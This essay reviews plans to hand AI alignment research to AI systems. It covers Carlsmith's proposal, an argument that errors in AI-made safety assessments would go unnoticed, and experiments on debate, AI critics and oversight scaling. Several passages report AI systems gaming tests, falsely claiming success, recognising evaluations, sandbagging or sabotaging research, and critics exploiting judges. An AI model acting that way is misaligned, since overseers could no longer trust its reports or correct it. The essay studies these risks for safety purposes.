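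Process-focused evaluation means using an AI's behavior on tasks people can judge to predict its behavior on tasks they can't. Developers could train a model on easy physics problems, test it on moderately hard ones, and use the result to estimate how far to trust it on very hard ones. They could also try to look inside the model to identify its goals. With perfect tools for this, they could know the model was doing its best even if they didn't understand its answer.

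### Three kinds of research

How far these methods have to stretch depends on the research. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A score improves | Reducing how often a model cheats on tests |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out whether training a model on insecure code makes it misbehave elsewhere |
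| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Deciding what all the evidence implies about whether a system is safe |

Carlsmith classifies research by the evidence available when people need a verdict, not by how much insight the work took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense, because people could test it with mathematics and measurement. A forecast for 2050 does count, because nobody can check it yet, even though it has a right answer.

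He is fairly optimistic about the first two kinds. Physicists and biologists have made a lot of clear progress and mostly agree about it. Companies also have strong financial reasons to automate these sciences, and what they learn about evaluating AI's work in biology should help with alignment experiments. Alignment researchers have some advantages over other scientists. They can repeat an experiment on a model at computer speed and inspect every part of it, while neuroscientists have only limited access to a living brain.

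The record of normal science is more mixed than this suggests. Psychology also uses experiments and statistics, yet most of the results tested in the large 2015 replication project failed to replicate. Carlsmith himself describes the study of AI behaviour as a form of psychology. The best reason to expect this research to be more reliable is that repeating an experiment on a model may take an afternoon, so mistakes needn't go uncorrected for years. That helps only if another researcher has access to the same model and repeats the experiment.

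Conceptual research, such as philosophy, futurism and political argument, worries Carlsmith much more, because disagreements there are so hard to resolve. It doesn't reassure him much that philosophers often agree on which papers are good even when they reject the conclusions, or that an AI would only have to match the best human work.

He expects that building a safe superintelligence will take a lot of conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build the expert-level AI researcher without much of it, just as a company could build an AI physicist without first making discoveries in physics. The comparison is fair for building the machine but less so for testing it, because a company can test an AI physicist with experiments but would have to test an AI philosopher by asking people who already disagree.

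### Using experiments to learn to judge arguments

Carlsmith's plan is to automate experimental work first, then use huge amounts of it to improve evaluation methods. AIs would run experiments in cases where somebody knows the answer but the people judging don't.

For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to reproduce those results with its help, using debate or some other method to judge what it told them. For philosophy, researchers could write arguments with subtle mistakes and find readers who miss them, then see whether AI assistance helps those readers find them. For forecasting, they could train an AI only on data up to a certain date and ask it what happened next. Carlsmith even suggests building a simulated civilisation, in which people could try out a policy and see its effects.

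Such experiments could show that a method doesn't work, and that alone would be valuable. A good result is harder to interpret. If readers using some method rejected all of 300 flawed arguments, the method might still let through as many as about one in 100 (at 95% confidence). That figure applies only to mistakes like those the experimenters planted. Nobody in 1870 could have planted the mistake about the aether, because physicists didn't know it was a mistake. Forecasts avoid this weakness, since events can reveal errors that no experimenter thought of, but they test predictions about the near future better than they test a definition of honesty.

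A LessWrong reader raised a different objection to the plan, arguing that normal science already relies on conceptual work. The reader had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they use as signals, and found two figures, about one millisecond and about ten. Someone who trusted only experiments would repeat both measurements and get the same two numbers. The reader thought one group had made a false assumption about what it was measuring, since the chemical apparently leaves the gap between the cells before the cells reabsorb it. The reader expected some of Carlsmith's examples of experimental alignment research to contain similar mistakes.

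Carlsmith replied that he had never denied that experiments take conceptual thinking. Once an AI suggests that the two groups measured different things, people can design an experiment to test this. The reader answered that this works only for the ideas an AI offers. As with Bostrom's oracle, people can usually check a gap that the AI points out, but not its claim that no gap exists.

Carlsmith then asked why this should be worse in alignment than elsewhere. A company that wants AI to invent better model designs or cure cancer also needs to know whether it is overlooking things, and will work hard on the problem. The reader roughly agreed, and expected AI that is poor at conceptual work to be poor at normal science too. This makes it less likely that AI will advance every other science while making no progress on alignment, but it doesn't show that the evaluation problem will be solved in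 time. Carlsmith acknowledges that companies might automate AI research long before biology, and might face the hard evaluation problems only with systems that are much more likely to scheme.

Another reader pointed out that research on more capable AI can ultimately be tested objectively, by revenue or by the production of chips and electricity, whereas alignment research relies on fallible human judgement. Capabilities research may therefore be easier to automate, however much effort goes into alignment. Carlsmith basically agreed that this was very possible, and expected laws and norms to play an important part in restraining the least cautious developers.

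### When a mistake allows no second attempt

Carlsmith himself raises the most serious difficulty for the plan. If an AI's bad advice ruins a training run, the company loses money and can try again, but there may be no second attempt if the AI introduces a critical flaw into a safety case, the structured argument that a system won't cause a catastrophe. Normal science has a good record largely because scientists correct their mistakes after failures, so that record is weak evidence about a judgement that has to be right the first time.

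The plan can't put off all such judgements until AI can help with them. Carlsmith grants that the safety case for the first AI alignment researcher is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk. He thinks people may be able to do this by themselves. That is more plausible than expecting them to judge a safety case for a superintelligence, since an expert-level system is less dangerous and its work is easier to follow. But they would still be making an important decision of the least checkable kind before they had the tools that are supposed to make such decisions reliable.

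Scheming would make this harder. Scientists have rarely had to judge work by colleagues who wanted the whole field to fail. A schemer could also withhold good research it was able to do, and inspecting its output would not reveal this. Carlsmith thinks the first AIs able to do expert alignment research may not scheme at all, especially if they arrive soon and resemble the models of 2025, which he considered quite unlikely to be scheming. If they do scheme, developers might detect and prevent it. As a last resort, developers could temporarily use schemers for experiments and proofs that people can check very thoroughly, while blocking every other way they could do harm. He calls this option quite scary and would first look for a different plan. Like the early proposals for a boxed oracle, it offers little help with conceptual research, which is harder to check.

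Leike, who now leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, puts more weight on repeated attempts. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him as saying that developers can improve their safeguards "incrementally with our models". The article also notes that fewer people now think alignment must succeed on the first try, although Yudkowsky and others still fear there won't be enough time for repeated attempts before AGI. Companies have released many successive models and corrected faults in each, which supports Leike, but only for faults that somebody noticed and that did limited damage. The safety case Carlsmith worries about could fail in a way that nobody notices until the damage is too great to undo.

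Anthropic's own researchers described that danger on the company's Alignment Science Blog in 2025. They expected near-term models to take on the first autonomous alignment projects on which later safety would depend. If those models are well aligned, later work becomes much easier, but if they are misaligned in a way that leads them to sabotage research, the company might trust them and fail to notice or undo the harm. The researchers therefore want to know beforehand whether a training process that appears to have succeeded really has. They are asking for better process-focused evaluation before the arrival of the AI researchers who, on Carlsmith's plan, would do most of the work of improving it.

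Some people who accept that current models behave well don't think this settles the matter. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". The disagreement is about whether methods that work on models people can still supervise will also work on models they can't. Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue that errors in automated alignment research would go unnoticed, so developers couldn't correct them.

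A developer doesn't have to hand over everything at once. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers trusting AIs fully with some tasks while keeping others under control, and expects this to matter well before anyone trusts AIs with all of them. A developer could then let AI run and interpret its experiments, where repeating the work will expose many mistakes, and let people decide whether to release the next model. They would still be reading evidence that AI had gathered and selected, and would need enough time to examine it. For this reason, Carlsmith wants developers to slow the growth of AI's capabilities even if automated alignment research succeeds.

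## The argument that errors in automated alignment research would go unnoticed

Bowkis and colleagues argue in a May 2026 paper that handing alignment research to AI could end in disaster even if none of the AIs involved is scheming. Much of the worry about this plan concerns scheming. Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's four authors, helped propose AI debate in 2018, so he has worked on the remedies that he and his colleagues now find inadequate.

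The paper describes a hypothetical company that builds a series of AI agents. People and copies of the current agent study how to align the next one. If the results look good enough, the company releases the next agent, which then helps study its successor. The hope is that each agent will be only slightly more capable than the last, so that the current agent can do the necessary research.

Each round has to produce an overall safety assessment, which is a judgement based on all the evidence of how likely the next agent is to be unsafe. Bowkis and colleagues count an agent as unsafe if it is scheming. The assessment may be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's opinion. It has to be calibrated, meaning that about one in a hundred systems given a 1% risk is unsafe. If the next agent will also do alignment research, the assessment has to cover whether people will be able to judge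 that research.

The argument has five premises:

1. Before it releases an agent, the company needs an overall safety assessment that is calibrated and shows a low risk.
2. To make one, somebody has to judge what proxies show about the agent, and combine many pieces of evidence that aren't independent.
3. People do both badly, and their errors are systematic. Agents that learn from people's judgements will make similar errors, which reviewers will tend to miss.
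4. Errors are harder to spot in AI's research than in people's.
5. The company can't wait for events to expose an error, because releasing the agent may cause the catastrophe.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must do these tasks reliably the first time, and that nobody yet knows how to train them to.

The argument is harder to answer because it assumes that nobody is sabotaging the research, so evidence that today's models don't scheme doesn't refute it. The agents can still misbehave under this assumption. The paper defines scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective, so an agent can occasionally cheat on a test without scheming. The paper cites developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task in 29% of samples. The testers could recognise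 these false successes because they knew the tasks were impossible, an advantage that a reviewer of new research doesn't have.

Even work that seems clear-cut requires judgement. An agent that searches another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to create, whether a transcript shows the behaviour, and how to present the results. Someone who reads only the report may never learn of these choices. At first, people would still set the goals and write the assessments. Later, agents would invent new methods and measures and write more of the assessments themselves, while people judged the results much as a foundation judges the work it funds.

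### Combining papers that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes ten papers, each giving evidence that the agent's successor isn't scheming. Every paper may be right about what it measured, but an assessment based on them can still be badly wrong if they all rely on the same false assumption. Bowkis and colleagues give no figures, but invented ones show how large the effect can be.

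Suppose people initially think a system is as likely to be unsafe as safe. Each paper reports a test that a safe system always passes and an unsafe one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, each pass halves the odds that the system is unsafe, so ten passes reduce those odds from 1:1 to 1:1,024, a risk of about 0.1%.

Suppose all ten tests assume that the system behaves in a test as it would in real use, and there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false. If it is false, an unsafe system passes all ten as easily as a safe one. An unsafe system's overall chance of passing is therefore 0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10.1%. Since a safe system always passes, the odds that the system is unsafe are about 0.101 to 1, and the risk is about 9%. Anyone who treated the tests as independent would report a risk more than 90 times too small.

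Ten passes are certain if the assumption is false but happen only about half the time if it is true, so seeing them raises the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to about 18%. Averaging a 90% chance of a 0.1% risk and a 10% chance of a 50% risk leaves out this update and so gives a risk of only about 5%.

| Papers with a favourable result | Risk if independent | Risk if a shared assumption has a 1% chance of being false | Risk if it has a 10% chance of being false |
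|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 34% | 35% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1.0% | 9.1% |

Ten more papers that rely on the same assumption would barely lower the risk, and no number of them could bring it below one in eleven. Ten papers that rely on a different assumption, with an independent 10% chance of being false, would lower it to about 1%. Research that reduced the chance of the original assumption being false to 1% would help about as much.

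The assumption about tests is a realistic example. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites Anthropic's examination of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers found internal signs that the model recognised a test in 29% of transcripts, though it mentioned this in only about 1%. When they suppressed those signs, the model behaved modestly worse. An experiment like this is more useful than another test that relies on the assumption, because it examines the assumption directly.

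The assessor first has to know what the papers share. It is easy to spot two papers that use the same technique, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are. For example, when someone tosses two coins, knowing how one landed doesn't help predict how the other landed or whether they match, but any two of these three facts determine the third. If errors in three papers were linked like this, someone who compared the papers two at a time would miss the link.

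The links between papers can also change. Many papers may reasonably ignore the possibility that a model manipulates its own training, because current models can't do it. If the next agent can, all those papers fail for the same reason.

A single decisive experiment would avoid the problem, but nobody has one. If the company asked an agent to pick the few most important papers for people to study closely, those people would have to trust the agent's choice. Safety engineers already draw diagrams that show how pieces of evidence depend on each other, and Bowkis and colleagues think such methods may help, but a diagram can't include an assumption that nobody has noticed.

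### Five reasons to expect hidden errors

People make these mistakes too, so the fourth premise needs reasons to think that AI's mistakes would be harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues give five.

Developers train AI on human approval more directly than any university trains its researchers. This training removes only the errors that judges notice. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Irving compared this to training a Go program against one weak opponent. After long enough, the program learns tricks that beat that opponent but loses badly to a strong player. The persuasion experiments described earlier also support this point, since people could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.

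AI may also make mistakes that no person would. The paper's example is an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Models can also pick up subtle clues about who wrote a text, so a model might recognize a test from details that no reviewer would think to check. This reason seems weaker than the first, because a strange mistake can be easy to see, as the file name is, and once someone finds one, a program can look for others like it.

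Copies of one model also have the same training and so many of the same blind spots. Jacob Pfau, another of the four, argued in a comment on Leike's blog that human science is trustworthy because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. He said a field staffed by one model, or a few similar ones, would lose this protection. A company could use models from several developers, which should help to the extent that those models learned from different data.

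The volume of work would also make errors harder to notice. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents, each producing 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time could get through about 100 million words a day, or roughly one ten-thousandth of that. Nobody needs to read every token, but people would depend on summaries, and Lermen adds that reviewers tend to stop double-checking once the first few results are correct. Volume also makes shared assumptions harder to trace, because an assessment may draw on far more papers.

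A method for aligning a superintelligence may rest on arguments that people can't follow at all. Formal proofs are a partial exception because a computer can check them, but somebody still has to understand the theorem.

These are reasons to expect a difference, but nobody has measured one. The paper says only that alignment research done by AI could contain more errors after review than comparable human research. It proposes an experiment that would help settle this, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI's help.

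### Two unfinished remedies

If people's approval is a poor guide to whether research is right, developers can't simply train agents on that approval. Bowkis and colleagues consider two alternatives.

Generalisation means relying on skill to carry over from tasks that people can judge to tasks they can't, as Clymer's plan did. Suppose developers want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The tasks are similar, and an agent that predicts well may have learned a lot about why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests measure honesty poorly, the agent has only learned to predict their results. To find out whether the skill has carried over, people would have to judge the experiments the agent designs, which they do badly.

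Models already do well at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this may not show that skills carry over easily, because people can judge writing fairly well, which lets developers train models on it directly.

Irving's experience has made him wary of relying on generalisation. He told 80,000 Hours about Sparrow, a model at DeepMind that had learned to avoid racist statements when it answered factual questions. The team later trained it to write poetry, and it readily wrote racist poems. His interviewer suggested that more capable models would generalise better. Irving thought this might be true, but said developers shouldn't count on it as much as they do.

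Scalable oversight, the other remedy, would have people judge the work in smaller parts, but some parts would still be hard to judge. For example, somebody would have to decide how much an experiment on a small, specially trained model reveals about the next agent, and experts may disagree about that. Dividing the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

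Combining the answers to the parts is a separate problem. The judge in the debate about prime numbers could add the answers up, but each part of a safety assessment gives a probability, and the right way to combine the probabilities depends on what the parts have in common. A debate could correctly assess all ten papers in the earlier example and still arrive at 0.1% instead of 9%. Bowkis and colleagues know of no existing method that handles this well.

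They suggest research that might reduce the problem. An agent could periodically design a few new studies that capture the findings of a large collection of papers. The developers would score these studies by how well a second agent, given only them, could predict the conclusions of the original papers. People would have fewer papers to check and fewer links to trace. But the score measures agreement with the original papers, so if they all share a false assumption, the new studies could repeat the error and still score well.

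### Replies to the argument

One reply is that human research has the same faults. The paper agrees, and says its third premise applies whoever does the work. Ten human researchers can share a false assumption, as physicists did about the aether. The argument therefore doesn't show that a company would be safe if it kept AI out of its research. If neither people nor AI can produce a trustworthy assessment, the company has a reason not to release the system.

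Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on mistakes being corrected, as they usually are in science, because an overconfident assessment would be exposed only when a dangerous system was released.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the AI Security Institute's alignment team, explains the difference as a trade-off between safe and direct feedback. A company that wants an AI to make money can let it trade with pretend money, then with real money, and eventually have it run a business. Each step is more informative but more costly if it fails, and the company can survive a failure and learn from it. Alignment research has only safer substitutes for the real test, such as asking people whether the research looks good, and these may mislead.

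A reader of the note replied that AI progress has been continuous so far, and that companies are releasing models more often, so each differs less from the last. If this continues, an unsafe agent may reveal itself while it is still too weak to do great harm. Irving expects a sharper change once models surpass people, because people will no longer understand what they are rewarding.

The fifth premise is stronger for the final assessment than for the research behind it. Other researchers can repeat an experiment on a current model and correct it at little risk, and companies do find faults in released models. But *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve their successors, notes that leading models have recently shown safety failures that people may not have clearly anticipated. It is somewhat reassuring about current models that people could correct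 these failures after they occurred, but the failures are also evidence that assessments made in advance can miss problems.

One reader thought the paper overstated the risk of overconfidence. In this reader's view, people will know that some of the research done by AI is bad but not which part, so they will give all of it less weight. Millions of papers by AI might then have no more influence than thousands by people, and the main harm would be slow progress.

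This is a good reply if people discount the research in the right way. In the earlier example, an assessor who counted each AI paper as a third of a paper would put the risk at 9% after ten papers, which is almost right. After thirty papers, the same assessor would put it at 0.1%, although the actual risk would still be about 9%. Because a fixed discount fails as the number of papers grows, assessors would have to limit the total confidence they take from research by similar agents, however much there is. A company in a hurry to release its next model would have reasons to set that limit too high.

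Another reader thought the framing of the problem was more likely to go wrong. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks priced bundles of mortgages with models that estimated how likely borrowers were to default together, using data from years when house prices had only risen. The reader argued that better ways of combining the evidence wouldn't have helped, because the framing had already determined what counted as evidence. Similarly, some aircraft flew into the ground while the autopilot did exactly what its specification required. Researchers from outside engineering had to point out that pilots could misunderstand what the autopilot was doing.

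Bowkis and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, since they list choosing research directions as another task that people judge badly. But in the worked example, the assessor knows about the shared assumption and gives it a 10% chance of being false, whereas the banks' analysts had little reason to question their assumption. When nobody has thought of the assumption, the calculation leaves it out and gives 0.1%. The objection therefore makes the paper's conclusion more worrying, and it suggests that outsiders with different ideas may help more than better statistics.

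An engineer who tests machines such as robots thought the paper overstated how much can't be checked. Engineers can list the kinds of situation that matter, measure how many of them the tests covered, and keep searching for any they missed. This turns part of a broad judgement into a measurement. The engineer acknowledged that this method doesn't help people combine linked pieces of evidence or show that a proxy is relevant, and that it works least well when a system behaves differently because it is being tested.

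### Responses since the paper appeared

Later papers have mostly accepted the difficulty but disagreed about what to do. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study of AI agents doing alignment work, cites Bowkis and colleagues in warning that its results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Lermen argues that people would need a trustworthy AI overseer to keep up with automated research, and that building one is itself a goal of alignment research.

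*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* goes further and calls fully automated alignment research close to a contradiction in terms. Building the final automated researcher is the last alignment work people will ever do, so they have to get it right by themselves. The paper allows a possible exception for an AI that faithfully simulates people, and considers some automation better than none if companies go ahead anyway.

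Irving and Pfau draw a more hopeful conclusion from their own argument. In June 2026 they helped launch Resolution, a nonprofit that is investing heavily in automated alignment research. It plans to check AI's work with mathematical theory and experiments, so that false progress would have to pass two different tests. Irving expects theory to be easier to automate, because a proof can be checked mechanically.

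Two filters help most when they fail for different reasons, as with the papers that relied on different assumptions. Resolution's founders admit their theories will be simplified models of real systems, so even a formal proof won't remove the need for experiments. They also say choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, much as Bob did in Yudkowsky's dialogue. If a theory and the experiments that test it use the same poor definition of honesty, both filters can pass the same mistake.

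Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (August 2026) describes a base grant of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The money may fund a much better test of automated alignment research than anyone has yet run. When the founders launched Resolution, they wrote that they were "not confident that automation will work in time", even if the AIs aren't scheming.

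## Experiments on people judging work they could not produce

Researchers have used similar experiments to test debate, AI critics and splitting a question into parts. They choose questions whose answers they know and put them to judges who know less about the subject than the AI does. Some judges get help and others don't, and the researchers count how often each group is right.

Researchers can score the judges because they already know the answers. If judges without help get 60 out of 100 questions right and judges who read a debate get 70, the debate raised the score by ten. Without an answer key, the researchers could count only how often the judges felt convinced, which is a poor measure of accuracy because false claims easily convinced people in the persuasion experiments.

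The answer key also limits what a score can show, because a test can only include questions that somebody has already settled. A method that works on those questions may work on unsettled ones too, but the score doesn't measure that.

### Debates with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 507 people recruited online, who judged statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Each judge chose between two statements, for instance that American policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft, or that it only funded early research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued, one for each statement, in three turns of up to 100 words, and the judge chose again. The share of judges who were right rose from 41.3% before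 the debate to 57.6% after it. Other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Part of the 16-point rise may not come from judges recognizing the truth. The debate group started below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if the judges had become confused and guessed. The percentages imply that this group had only about 90 members, too few to show that its final score of 57.6% is better than guessing. The nine-point gap between the two groups at the end could also be due to chance.

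Two further results are more encouraging. Carro and colleagues found that 75% of answers were right when judges rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, though only about a quarter of answers met that threshold. Having small groups vote, with more confident members' votes counting for more, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the groups discuss the debate before voting did not improve accuracy further.

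*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 68 judges, half chosen for their mainstream views about COVID-19 and half for their sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical masks. In 448 debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued with citations, and judges could question them. In another 448 sessions, judges consulted a single adviser. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one adviser.

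A single adviser did the most harm when it argued for a wrong answer to a judge who already had the right one. This happened in 140 sessions, and in about half of them the judge gave up the right answer.

Debate looks good in these experiments partly because the alternative was so bad. Both teams made their lone adviser defend a side whether or not it was true, while an AI in ordinary use gives the answer it rates as most likely and is often right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people difficult questions, of which GPT-4 had answered 75% correctly, and told them the model was usually but not always right. Half of them read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This helped on the questions the model had got wrong but gave no advantage overall.

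In the second experiment, people searched the web to check long answers that GPT-4 had written, and some also had a research plan from the model. People with and without the plan became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. A person who still believes the AI after looking something up may therefore be no more reliable than one who believed it without checking.

### Showing evidence and splitting the question

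For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to fact-check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and individual people judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time.

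The researchers then gave people different parts of the AI's work on those hard sentences. Unaided individuals were right 69.3% of the time, and those who saw only web search results and quotations from the pages were right 73.3% of the time. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped a lot when the verdict was right but made people less accurate than unaided judges when it was wrong, so it didn't help overall. Two write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts, in effect a one-round debate, didn't help either, and people did significantly better with the search results and quotations alone.

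Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and people who were shown evidence decided the rest. That was higher than the AI's accuracy alone, which is the relevant comparison when an AI is the better judge on average. When the researchers later tested the same pool of people, who by then had more practice, unaided accuracy had risen to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped them, and the full write-up with verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

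In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat this success on a wider range of tasks. They collected answers from more than 420 people to questions about science, facts, long texts and deception. GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority vote of the human judges was right 49.9% of the time. The best way of dividing the questions between them scored 69.3%, a gain too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's stated confidence was a poor guide to which questions these were.

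They also tested splitting questions into parts. On 191 questions where the AI was least confident, it divided each question into about nine parts, answered those where its confidence was high, left the rest to people, and combined the results into one answer. Compared with unaided people, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on questions that need a web search, but fell by 42 on graduate-level science.

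The gain on long texts is weak evidence that splitting makes people better judges, because the AI sent them only 0.5% of the parts. The loss in science rests on very few questions, because the selection rule allows only about 15.

The result on deception is more informative. Judges had to decide, for example, whether an AI in a conversation was pursuing a hidden aim, and splitting the task into sub-questions made no difference. When the conversation was about gardening, so were the sub-questions, and nobody was asked whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Splitting a task works only if one of the parts covers what people need to know, and here a machine had chosen the parts.

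### AI critics with AI judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like a weaker AI they trust to do some of the judging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A strong model wrote an answer and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was correct. Neither debater had to defend something it rated as false, which makes the comparison with a lone adviser fairer than in the experiments on people.

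The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models. The judges in those pairs improved by 14 to 16 points under the main set of instructions, on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the improvement came from accepting fewer wrong answers, a drop of 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judges rejected about as few correct answers as before. Accepting fewer wrong answers matters most when good answers are rare. A single critique achieved nearly all of the improvement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

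In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the criticism. In these two pairs, judges reported that the critic disagreed but often didn't check whether the critic was right. This explanation is plausible but far from established, because there were only five pairs.

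Carro and colleagues also found that debate affects AI judges differently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than random guessing.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) asked how far apart an overseer and the system it oversees can be. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* they used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. If one player is rated 400 points below another, the expected chance of winning is

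1 / (1 + 10<sup>400/400</sup>) = 1/11, or about 9%.

The team had models of different ability play four games against each other, with one overseeing and the other trying to get past it. They then estimated how well a chain of overseers would do if the first were 400 points below the final system in general ability. In the chain, each model that passes inspection helps to inspect a stronger one, much as in the company that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Every step has to succeed, so if each of three steps has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is only 73%.

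With the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game in which players try to identify a hidden killer), 10.0% for finding malicious code planted in a program, and 9.4% for a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a company. The debate judge, however, chooses between two answers and would be right half the time by guessing.

The low figure for planted code makes the results look more alarming than they were. More capable models won more often because more of their malicious programs worked, but they hid the working ones no better than weaker models did. The programs were also simpler than real attacks.

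### Training a model to win approval

In the experiments described so far, the models had no chance to learn from the judge's mistakes. Training gives them that chance because it rewards whatever the judge accepts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics and let a weaker Gemini model decide which solutions earned a reward. They kept the correct answers out of the training and used them only to check how well it was working.

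Without a critic, the model's accuracy on new problems rose at first and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. The model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so someone who saw only the approval would have thought training was going well.

The researchers then also trained the same model to play a critic, rewarding it when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near the peak. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

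The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge tended to believe the longer text. Limiting the critic to 150 words or fewer fixed this, but may have excluded objections that needed more room. Kenton and colleagues suspect that debate training will usually go wrong in this way unless developers restrict the players. This case was easy to notice because the critic won so often, but detecting a critic that wins slightly too often would require knowing the right answers.

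Human judges can be exploited in the same way. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training a model on human approval made its wrong answers more convincing to the people judging them. This is direct evidence for Bowkis and colleagues' worry that training on approval removes only the mistakes judges notice. The later work on mathematics shows one way to reduce the problem, though it used a machine as the judge and a subject where every answer is right or wrong.

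### What earlier experiments had suggested

Much of the early work on debate used questions about a long story that the judge hadn't read. In 2022, short debates did not help judges. Khan and colleagues got better results in 2024 with AI debaters that could quote from the hidden story. According to Recchia and colleagues, judges in that study did worse with a more capable single adviser because they agreed with it more often. In debates, however, judges did better when the debaters were made more persuasive.

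A quotation from a story the judges haven't read gives them new information, so the debaters may have helped mainly by finding the right passage. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage of debate shrinks when judges can read the story themselves. A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton tested weak AI judges who could see all the material on mathematics, code, logic and picture questions. The judges did somewhat better with debate than with a single adviser, but not consistently better than when they answered without help. The more recent work on critics explains part of these mixed results, since some judges check what a critic tells them and others don't.

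OpenAI also published work in 2024 on AI critics, which helped people find bugs in AI-written code but sometimes reported bugs that weren't there. According to Jain and colleagues, the critic did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone. In their own fact-checking experiment, people working with AI did better than the AI alone. Xu and colleagues tried to achieve this across many tasks, but people working with AI did only slightly better than the AI alone.

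### Which tasks benefited

The results are easier to understand when grouped by the evidence a judge could look at to settle the question. The studies used different scales and starting points, so the sizes of the changes aren't strictly comparable.

| Task | What could settle it | Judges | Help | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Worked examples | AI | Critic | +14 and +16 |
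| Programs | An input on which the program fails | AI | Critic | +14 in one pair, none in two |
| Hard fact-checking | A quotation from a web page | People | Evidence only | +4 |
| Hard fact-checking | A quotation from a web page | People | Debate | None |
| COVID-19 claims | A journal article | People | Debate | +7 |
| Little-known technology | The debaters' arguments | People | Debate | +16, from below 50% |
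| Spotting deception | No single item | People | Splitting | None |

Help seems to work best where somebody can point to a particular item, such as a quotation or a test case. The fact-checking experiment supports this most directly, since the AI's quotations helped but its opposing arguments didn't. But such an item isn't enough by itself. For the two pairs of models that gained nothing on code, a failing input would have settled the matter, but their judges didn't use it.

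The debates about little-known technology are the main exception. They produced the largest gain for human judges, who had no source to check. But those judges started below 50%, so the true effect may be much smaller.

### Testing questions without an answer key

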